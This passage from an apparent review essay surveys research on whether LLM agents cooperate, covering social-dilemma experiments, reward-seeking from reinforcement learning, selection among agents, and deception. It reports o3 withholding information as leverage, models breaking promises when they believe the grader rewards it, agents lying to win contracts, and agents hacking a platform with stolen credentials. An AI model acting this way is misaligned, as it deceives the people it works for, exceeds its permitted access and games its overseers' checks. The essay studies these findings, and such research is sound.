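| **Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking** | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 / R1** | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking** | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in every pair, but the size of the difference varied enormously. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because the researchers only turned on reasoning in the same model, and cooperation fell by just 4 to 6 points. OpenAI's o1 differs from GPT-4o in its training as well as in how long it reasons, so training could explain much of the gap. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without explicit reasoning.

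GPT-4o, one of the older models, cooperated far more often than people, who cooperate in about 37% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Its cooperation may come more from training to be a helpful assistant than from human text.

Li and Shirado also tested whether models would pay to punish one player for treating another badly. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its non-reasoning counterpart, so the drop in punishment was less consistent than the drop in cooperation.

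Finally, the researchers put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds, in every possible mix. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. The o1 agents contributed more as the game went on, but the GPT-4o agents cut their contributions by a larger amount.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between two institutions, a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's pot grew by 60% before its members split it equally. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost one token and took three from its target. The prompt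 didn't tell agents what to aim for.

| Model | Average contribution | Share choosing sanctions | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
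| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

The four highest contributors were traditional models, and the five lowest were reasoning set-ups. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, the opposite of what we would expect if longer reasoning caused selfishness.

More reasoning effort did not increase the earnings of o3-mini's groups. At the highest setting, agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if everybody had kept their tokens and nobody had punished anyone. Punishment is the likely reason, since each punishment destroys four tokens in total and these agents punished more, relative to how much they rewarded, than any other model's agents.

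### Newer models don't follow a single trend

By 2026, switching reasoning off no longer made much difference to whether models cooperated. In CoopEval's one-off games with no special rules, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected with or without reasoning. This suggests that reasoning alone doesn't explain the loss of inherited cooperation, because if it did, the models should still have cooperated with reasoning switched off.

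*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in repeated games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Explicit reasoning again had little effect on cooperation. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it.

The developer mattered much more. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 mini. It also fell between two generations of the smaller "nano" models, from 15.1% to 1.5%. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Anthropic's larger models all cooperated about 70% of the time. Google's models became more cooperative as they improved, which is hard to reconcile with a general law that capability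 reduces cooperation.

Cooperation in a repeated game may be a strategy for earning more later, so frequent cooperation doesn't prove that a model is prosocial. The last round is more informative, because the agents knew when the game would end and nobody could punish a final defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso notes that Claude may not have applied the reasoning that makes defection attractive at the end.

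The results for the largest models are less certain than those for the smaller ones. They come from one trial per combination, and the largest models played only against programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat (copying the opponent's last move), while the smaller models also played one another.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Which strategy is dominant depends on an agent's goals, so the simplest explanation for the 2025 results, that reasoning reveals the dominant strategy, is incomplete. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a player loses half a unit for each unit it contributes, and the group's total rises by one unit. An agent with a λ above 0.5 should therefore contribute however long it reasons. If a model stops contributing once it works out these payoffs, its earlier generosity was probably a habit rather than a stable concern for the group.

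This explanation also predicts that reasoning models will help when helping is free. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with ten copies of a model over 20 rounds. Each agent earned money by completing tasks that required information held by other agents. Sending information cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

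To find out why groups fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, agents only had to answer them. When software answered all the requests, agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit their work. The table gives the number of tasks completed as a percentage of perfect play, for five of the eight models:

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
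|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work but didn't share. In 39% of its private notes, it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. o3-mini's figure is more puzzling, because the model answered 95% of requests in normal play. It may have reacted badly to the automated requests, which went to every holder of a missing piece in every round.

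Withholding information gained o3 nothing, so it was not a dominant strategy, and it did not follow o3's stated objective. o3 seems to have treated the task as a negotiation, although the rules didn't call for one. Explicitly telling o3 to send information when asked raised its output by 83%, while a bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled it. An operator with such agents might therefore get more from a small bonus than from a clearer instruction.

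Across the eight models in the paper, general ability didn't predict performance in either direction. Its correlation with tasks completed was only 0.16, but with so few models, even a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected.

### What training for reward can teach

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which trains them on scored attempts and can strengthen habits that nobody meant to reward. Suppose a model shares information in half its attempts at a task and withholds it in the other half. It succeeds in 40% of the attempts where it shares and 60% of those where it withholds. If training made each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, withholding would rise from 50% of attempts to 60% after one round and 69% after two.

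Evolutionary biologists describe this with the Price equation. In a simple case like this one, it says that

change in average trait = Cov(trait, reward) ÷ average reward,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the trait and the reward rise and fall together. Here it is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5, which gives the increase of 0.1 in the first round. A trait doesn't have to cause the reward to spread. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but traits that tended to accompany good actions became more common and traits that accompanied bad ones became rarer.

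Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread.

Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader wants and doing that, is one trait that might spread. It can raise the score on almost any task, while a good coding habit raises it only on coding tasks. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

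In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

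| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so later in training the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations, although the strength of the trend varied.

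This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but the link to prosociality is an inference. The grader's reward isn't the same as the points in a prisoner's dilemma, and a reward-seeker will cooperate if it thinks cooperating scores well. The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty. On a platform, such an agent might be reliable wherever it expects somebody to check its work and unreliable elsewhere, which would make monitoring more important.

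Training erodes cooperation only where cooperating lowers the score. Most maths problems involve no partner to cheat, so training on them need not make a model less generous. The danger is greater with agents that share resources. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes test environments in which an automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task. An agent that flooded a shared database to finish sooner would not lose points under such a scorer, and would score higher if waiting made it miss the deadline.

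### Tests, instructions and defaults

A prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels and a list of payoffs looks like a textbook exercise, where the standard answer is to defect. Newer models may have learned to recognise the exercise, in which case their choices would be weak evidence of how they treat partners at work. Or they may just follow instructions more closely. CoopEval told agents to maximise their own points, so a model that defected was doing what the prompt asked.

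Following instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues' agents also scored poorly without a contract when not told what to maximise. The same models cooperated almost perfectly when told to maximise the group's total, so they could still cooperate but had lost the tendency to do so unprompted. Without a stated goal, they may have treated collecting points as the task.

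Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, studied this default in a more elaborate setting. Agents earned credits by doing tasks and paid ten credits a round to keep running. The system would shut down any agent whose balance fell below zero. Each agent chose between packages that paid different amounts to itself and to another agent, which wouldn't learn of the choice.

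Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other agent's credits as highly as its own, and would let itself be shut down to keep the other agent running. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, stable cooperation requires each agent to value the other's payoff at least two thirds as much as its own, so equal weight is more than enough. GPT-5.6 Sol gave equal weight only to agents described as its continuation, as a copy of itself or as having similar goals. It became more generous when future partners could see its choices, as a self-interested agent protecting its reputation would.

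Another version of the prompt described the task as an evaluation that would run many times, with success measured by the average number of credits a model obtained. Cooperation then fell sharply in GPT-5.6 Sol and in GLM 5.3, the third model tested. Because the prompt both announced a test and stated an objective, we can't tell from the drop alone which of the two mattered.

If copies of a model all make the same choice, helping one another can raise their average, so an agent pursuing the objective had a reason to cooperate with its copies. Claude Fable 5.1 favoured its copies in this version, but the other two models mostly chose whatever gained them the most immediately. They seem to have defected in response to the idea of a score more than to the objective itself, much as a model trained for reward might.

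Few responses mentioned a test. GLM 5.3 mentioned one in 19% of its baseline responses and in 46% of its responses to the version that announced an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4 of 400 responses across all versions, even though the announcement strongly affected its choices. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it took the situation to be real. Perrault and Wilder also warn that current models' dispositions aren't very stable and can change dramatically with a change in wording.

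### Would a superintelligence cooperate?

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument about training. They imagine three AI reservation systems in San Francisco that make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to demand that doesn't exist. Each system does its job perfectly, yet fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

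Trivedi and colleagues blame a "solipsistic" approach to development, which assumes the world doesn't adapt to the AI. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the probability of reaching a new state depends on the current state and the agent's action, but not on the agent's policy. Once developers release the agent, people and other AIs learn its policy and adapt to it, so those probabilities change. The more aggressively an agent exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the more reason others have to abandon the pattern.

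Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence might not predict these reactions, because its training data can't contain responses to its own release. They also point out that a situation may have several equilibria, some much better than others, and that a powerful system can tip everyone into a bad one. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society reaches the good equilibria, so even an AI with excellent values could fail at it.

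The argument is persuasive about the risk but less persuasive about how likely failure is. Historical data include many cases of people adapting to new technologies, and developers can retrain a system after its release. Current methods have also produced some models that respond sensibly to other players. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after it defected. But those are textbook games, and a market full of competing AIs would be much less familiar.

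Developers can also choose different training. Trivedi and colleagues urge them to do so, and call for tests against opponents that adapt and for treating institutions as part of the design from the start. Affonso's results differ between developers, which suggests that such choices matter, although we can't tell from his data which part of the training was responsible.

Early evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen good traits as well as weaken them. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, and the models did better on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker ones with other models. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.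 Being truthful differs from giving up a payoff for a partner, so training for cooperation needs to be tested separately.

Højmark and colleagues warn that any such training may fail to distinguish a model that has acquired the intended trait from one that wants the grader's approval, because both can score equally well. Their method could help tell the two apart. Researchers could give one copy of a trained model documents implying that graders reward cooperation, and another copy documents implying that graders reward individual profit, then have both play the same social dilemmas. If only the first copy cooperated, the training would have taught the model to seek graders' approval, and the model might stop cooperating if its beliefs about what they reward changed.

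## Whether prosocial agents survive competition and deliberate exploitation

A population of agents can become less prosocial through selection, even if none of its members changes. Owners tend to copy, buy and keep the agents that earn the most. If generosity lowers an agent's earnings, selfish agents will gradually replace even well-trained generous ones.

Suppose altruistic agents give away half of what they produce, selfish agents keep everything, and each type grows in proportion to what it keeps. If a new generation replaces all the agents at once, the ratio of altruists to selfish agents halves each time. Altruists who start with a 99 to 1 majority lose it in the seventh generation, when the ratio reaches 99 to 128. If only 40% of the agents are replaced each round, they lose it in round 15.

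### Who decides which agents spread

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, warned that evolution could favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that people choose which AIs to keep, and can choose docile and obedient ones even in a fiercely competitive market. They accept that AIs that reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger.

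However, people who choose agents by price can end up with traits that nobody wanted. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts, solved arithmetic problems and earned money for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for output length instead, some prompts ended up with instructions such as "Do not write a single word", and accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because agents that wrote out less of their working were cheaper to run but made more mistakes.

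The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback, so accuracy could decline without any of them pursuing its own interest. Accuracy didn't fall when the researchers replaced agents at random, so the decline wasn't a side effect of rewriting the prompts. The experiment didn't involve generosity, but customers could select against it in the same way, because they will notice a late translation more easily than the queries their agent held back for the sake of others.

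### The farming game

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether prosocial agents can resist this pressure by choosing their trading partners. Half the farms in his model grow barley and half grow hops. In each round, every farm meets a random farm of the other kind. If both agree to trade, they make beer, and each decides how to divide its beer between sending it to humans and investing it in expansion. Some farms then die, and farms that invested more are more likely to win the vacant places. Each farm follows a constitution, a short list of written principles, and passes it on to any new farm it wins.

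Partners can see each other's constitutions before they trade. Sending beer to humans doesn't benefit the farms, even as a group, so the game is harder for prosocial agents than an ordinary social dilemma, where cooperators at least help one another.

Chassang compares four constitutions:

- **Simple altruists** send at least half their beer to humans and trade with anyone.
- **First-order enforcers** also share, but reject partners that don't commit to sharing.
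- **Recursive enforcers** also reject partners that aren't equally strict about their own partners.
- **Pragmatic enforcers** adjust both their sharing and their strictness to how many others do the same.

In theory, simple altruists lose to selfish farms for the reason given above. First-order enforcers can keep selfish farms out at first. But while everyone shares, a farm loses nothing by dropping its rule against selfish partners, so farms without the rule can become common by chance, and selfish farms can then trade with them. Adding a rule against farms that trade with selfish ones doesn't help, because farms lose nothing by dropping that rule either. The recursive rule solves this problem because the other farms will refuse to trade with any farm that drops part of it.

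### Why recursive enforcers collapse once they are a minority

Suppose recursive enforcers send half their beer to humans and trade only with one another, which leaves the selfish farms to trade among themselves. Enforcers keep half of what they make and selfish farms keep all of it. The table shows how much beer an average farm of each type has left for expansion, if each successful trade gives each partner one unit:

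| Selfish farms' share of the population | Enforcer | Selfish farm |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| **One third** | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **50%** | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **90%** | 0.05 | 0.90 |

When selfish farms are few, they die out because they rarely find a partner. Once they make up more than a third of the population, they grow faster than the enforcers. Enforcers in a small minority reject almost every farm they meet, then give away half of the little beer they make. When 90% of farms are selfish, an enforcer grows only one eighteenth as fast as a selfish farm, while a simple altruist would grow half as fast as a selfish farm.

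Selfish farms therefore need a third of the population to take over, but enforcers need two thirds to take it back. With ten farms, Chassang's formulas give a single selfish farm about a 1 in 38 chance of taking over a population of enforcers, and a single enforcer a 1 in 19,683 chance of taking over a selfish one. If farms rarely switch type and are equally likely to switch in either direction, they will all be selfish nearly all the time in the long run.

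However, the long run can be very long. With 100 farms, a single selfish farm's chance is below one in a hundred million billion by the same formula. Changes that affect many farms at once, such as a software update that weakens the same rule in all of them, are a much greater danger to a large population of recursive enforcers.

Pragmatic enforcers avoid this problem by behaving like selfish farms while they are in the minority, trading with everyone and sharing nothing. Once they make up at least half the population, they can trade only with one another, but they don't start sharing until they reach a higher threshold. If they eventually share half their beer, this threshold must be at least two thirds. With the threshold set this high, they never grow more slowly than selfish farms. Chassang proves that when mutations are very rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers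 at least half the time. But humans get nothing from them while they are below the threshold.

### What happened with language models

Chassang also simulated the game with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, making every farm's decisions. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced in each round. All the farms started with the same constitution, and Chassang ran ten simulations for each of the four constitutions. The average results were:

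| Starting constitution | Beer sent to humans | Share of all beer | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple altruist** | 2,371 | 13.9% | 17,016 | 99% |
| **First-order enforcer** | 3,412 | 21.6% | 15,787 | 92% |
| **Recursive enforcer** | 3,472 | 26.7% | 13,034 | 76% |
| **Pragmatic enforcer** | 4,334 | 33.0% | 13,162 | 77% |

Recursive enforcers sent humans a larger share of the beer than first-order enforcers did, but they rejected so many trades that humans got almost the same amount. Pragmatic enforcers sent the most, but humans still got only about half of the 8,500 units they would have received if the simple altruists had kept sharing half. Sharing declined under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, it averaged about 6% among farms that had started as simple altruists, first-order enforcers or recursive enforcers.

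The pragmatic constitution in the simulation was more generous than the one in the theory. It called for farms to send humans 30% even if their partner didn't commit to sharing, and it relaxed the trading rules when average sharing fell below 40%. The simulation therefore supports adjusting to circumstances, but it doesn't test the theory's advice to stop sharing altogether when in a minority.

Selection wasn't the only cause of the decline. In each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten possible principles from scratch. At that rate, half the farms would lose their original sharing rule in about 27 rounds even if sharing had no effect on growth. The model also revised every constitution at the end of each round. Unlike Pilgrim and colleagues, Chassang did not run a version with random replacement, so his figures can't separate the effects of selection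 and rewriting.

The ranking partly held up with other models. With Qwen3-8B and in two single runs with GPT-5 mini, pragmatic enforcers sent humans the most beer and simple altruists the least. But in one of the GPT-5 mini runs, first-order enforcers did better than recursive ones.

Enforcement also requires agents that are willing to exclude others. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let language-model agents in a simulated fishery propose laws and vote on them. Laws that would expel a named member made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those passed. Chassang's farms often refused trades, which is much milder than expelling a member. An operator that relies on agents to police one another should still check that they will do so.

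Bad conduct can also spread from one agent to another without anyone copying the agents themselves. Chassang points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents exchanged stolen credentials and attack methods on a message board. One recognised that the attack went beyond its intended task but decided to continue, partly because its peers were doing it. Another called the attack unethical and refused.

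### Visible and hidden dispositions

Chassang's enforcers depend on seeing their partners' constitutions. He draws on earlier economic research showing that preferences can act as a commitment when others can observe them, in which case evolution doesn't necessarily favour agents that care only about their own payoffs.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, whether cooperators earn more than selfish agents depends on whether cooperators can recognise one another. If they can, and they defect against everyone else, they get 3 from each other and 1 from selfish agents. Selfish agents get 1 from everybody, so cooperators always earn more on average. If nobody can tell the types apart and cooperators cooperate with everyone, selfish agents get 5 from each cooperator they meet and always earn more.

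Cooperators can out-earn selfish agents without recognising them perfectly. Suppose cooperators always recognise one another but sometimes mistake a selfish agent for a cooperator. If nearly everyone is a cooperator, they earn more as long as they identify more than half of the selfish agents they meet. They must identify more than 60% if cooperators make up half the population, and about 85% if they make up a tenth. Rarer cooperators must be more accurate because they meet fewer cooperators, so they have fewer gains to offset the losses from their mistakes.

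Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a much bleaker conclusion about imperfect recognition. In their model, machines make copies of themselves and goods for people. An efficient machine makes one copy to replace itself and devotes the rest of its output to goods, while a self-promoting machine makes more copies and fewer goods.

If buyers can see exactly how each machine is programmed, low prices can stop self-promoting machines from spreading, because firms have little reason to supply electricity to machines whose copies sell for little. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the only stable outcome is an economy that makes machines and nothing for people. Ely and Szentes prove that this is still the only stable outcome when buyers have an almost perfect signal of how many copies a machine makes.

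Cooperation is easier to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma because an agent can only cooperate or defect, whereas a machine in Ely and Szentes' model can be very slightly selfish. As the deviation gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the machine's advantage in making copies, so a small enough deviation always benefits the machine. A machine that makes 1% more copies than the others would double its numbers relative to theirs in about 70 generations. Similarly, a platform might catch agents that deliver nothing but miss those that do slightly less careful work each year.

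The result assumes that people can't correct the software and that every machine loads its own code onto the machines it builds. Developers can prevent small errors from accumulating by installing each new agent from a verified master copy, but this wouldn't stop an owner from choosing a more selfish agent.

### One defector in a shared project

A single unreliable agent can also ruin a group that would otherwise succeed. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six agents 40 units each and asked them to contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, all six risked losing everything they had left. The group could reach that target if every agent contributed 2 units each round.

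Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. A deliberate saboteur could cause the same failure, but Qwen probably wasn't exploiting the group deliberately. It skipped the last round just as often when its contribution was essential, and when the risk was high, it could expect to lose much more than it saved.

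Groups that contributed more than necessary, such as those of Claude Haiku 4.5, could absorb the missing contribution. But the surplus that protects a group from mistakes also lets free-riders profit. If one player contributed nothing, the other five could still reach the target by contributing 24 units each, leaving the free-rider with 40 units and the others with 16 each. Agents in the experiment took advantage of generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna usually contributed about 20 units, but only 10.5 when it played with five copies of Grok 4.20, which gave far more than necessary.

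### Owners who switch generosity off

An owner may be able to make an agent selfish with a prompt instead of training. Huynh and colleagues also ran their game with no risk of loss, so that contributing helped nobody. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 18 units on average and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 19.9. When the prompt said that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered, they gave 0.3 and 1.4. At 90% risk, when contributing could save the group, both kept giving about 20 units under the same prompt, although an owner could write a harsher one.

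Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated what happens when owners copy one another. Each of 512 users chose one of three models and gave it either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction. The model's strategy then played in groups of 4 or 64. Users could see how much others earned and tended to copy the choices of those who earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from 0 for the worst possible total to 100 for the best:

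| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| **Collective risk** | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| **Shared resource** | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Small groups did better partly because some of them, by chance, contained only generous agents. If half the users are Collective, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being all Collective, and such groups earn enough to attract imitators. In a group of 64, the chance is practically zero.

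Whether prosocial agents survive also depends on whom their owners compare themselves with. In Huynh and colleagues' game, members of the same group face the same risk, so the one that contributes least always has the highest expected payoff. In a simulated population of only six agents, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, groups chosen this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, agents could also copy members of other, more successful groups, and selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A platform that publishes rankings should therefore compare agents across many groups, not just with their own partners.

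Selection doesn't always favour selfish agents. Under CoopEval's contracts, agents that failed to cooperate became less common. In repeated games without such contracts, the results have depended on the model and the setting. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), cooperation rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but fell among GPT-4o agents. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents kept cooperating over 100 generations, although the stability of their cooperation depended on which agents interacted with which.

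### Agents that imitate cooperators

If cooperators get better partners, selfish agents have a reason to look like cooperators. Suppose a selfish farm in Chassang's game copies the recursive enforcers' constitution word for word but sends no beer to humans. Enforcers that judge it by its constitution will trade with it, and it will keep twice as much beer as they do. The ratio of enforcers to imitators then halves each generation, as it did for simple altruists.

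Language models already make false claims to win business. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts by describing their abilities to a client that couldn't check their claims. The prompts described each agent's true abilities and gave it the goal of winning. Even when the prompts didn't mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions. GPT-4o judged which claims were false, and its judgments closely matched those of human reviewers. In a version that allowed deception, Qwen3-Max won 12% of contracts at first. After it reviewed an earlier session and revised its own instructions, it won 56% and made false claims more often.

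These agents lied about their abilities, not about how cooperative they were. But a promise to share is at least as easy to fake as a claim about experience, and a client may take longer to find out that the promise was false.

### What a stranger could check

A published constitution shows what a developer says an agent should do. Chassang notes that it is harder to verify that the agent applies the constitution to every important decision, and that checking this might expose a company's internal information and trade secrets. Asking the agent isn't a reliable way to learn how it will act either. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, three of the five models usually answered correctly when asked whether contributing or keeping their units would earn more, but they contributed almost the same amount whichever option earned more.

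An agent's strategy is easier to inspect when it is written as code. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, each model wrote its strategy as a short program, which a developer could read and test before deployment. A program that behaves well in a test can still behave badly in use, because its moves depend on what the other players do, but a developer can look for rules in the code that would cause this. Most agents have no such program, because a language model decides what to do as it goes along. A trusted host could certify which model and prompt an agent is using, but the certificate would have to cover later changes to the prompt, and it still wouldn't show how the agent will respond to an unfamiliar situation.

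A record of past conduct is harder to fake than a promise, provided the record itself is genuine. Even then, an imitator may find a good record easy to build. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and gives 5 to a player who defects on a cooperator. An agent that cooperates with nine cooperative partners and then defects on a tenth earns 32 points, while one that cooperates with all ten earns 30. The imitator loses nothing relative to a sincere cooperator while it builds its reputation, because both earn 3 points from each partner. It can also wait for an unusually valuable job before it defects.

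Chassang suggests that agents could choose partners by their past actions in particular situations instead of by their constitutions. A selfish farm would then have to send humans as much beer as an altruist would to keep its partners, for as long as other farms kept checking. Imitation would then do little harm, but only for conduct that partners can observe. In the software manual example, neither agent could see how carefully the other had worked, so a record of completed deliveries would look the same for a careful agent and a careless one.

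## Training cooperative agents compared with enforcing cooperation

A developer can try to make an agent careful even when nobody will check its work. The developer chooses the training data, the rewards and the default instructions, and the agent carries any cooperative habits these produce to every platform it joins. A platform operator can't change the agent, but decides which agents may join, what to monitor and what happens to agents that break the rules. The operator can enforce these rules on any agent, whoever built it, as long as it can observe the agent's conduct. The agent's owner can undo much of the developer's work with a single prompt.

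Before relying on a trained habit of cooperation, an operator would want to know whether it carries over to situations the training didn't include, and whether selfish partners can exploit it.

### Asking for cooperation in the prompt

The easiest way to make a model more cooperative is to ask for cooperation in the prompt. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) gave GPT-3.5 altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish personas and had it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a one-off dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. The personas changed the model's choices in roughly the expected ways, especially in the dictator game. In the repeated game, the cooperative personas showed some signs of reciprocity, treating partners as those partners had treated them.

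Prompts are less reliable when cooperating lowers an agent's payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games where moral norms conflicted with payoffs. Even when the prompt made the moral issue explicit, agents often failed to act on it if doing so meant earning less. Huang and colleagues' prompt, which replaced the agent's goal, worked far better.

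It also seems harder to prompt for reciprocity than for generosity. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) prompted a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to play strategies like tit-for-tat. The model did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but similar prompts didn't produce robust cooperation in two bargaining games. The same persona prompt can be used in any game, but the model still has to work out which actions count as cooperation there.

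### Fine-tuning on worked examples

Lu and colleagues changed GPT-4o's preferences with further training. They first had the model play three games that economists use to measure people's social preferences. Chen, Hansen and Lu describe the result as "nice but naïve" in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*. The model's aversion to ending up with more than its partner was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and its choices barely changed with the payoffs.

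The researchers then trained two new versions. *Homo economicus* maximises its own payoff. *Homo moralis*, a type that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced, gives weight 1 − κ to the payoff it expects and weight κ (kappa) to the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a *homo moralis* facing a cooperator gets a utility of 3 from cooperating and 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, from defecting. It cooperates if κ is at least one half, but the estimate for people is 0.10, and for unmodified GPT-4o it was indistinguishable from zero. Facing a known defector, the agent gets 3κ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if κ is above one third. Any agent with a κ high enough to cooperate with a cooperator in this game will therefore also cooperate with a known defector and be exploited, as happened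 with λ.

In Lu and colleagues' games, one player moved first, which gave a moral agent a better option. It could plan to cooperate when moving first, return cooperation and punish defection. If everybody followed that plan, nobody would defect and nobody would have to be punished, so in such games a *homo moralis* can refuse to be exploited without breaking its own rule.

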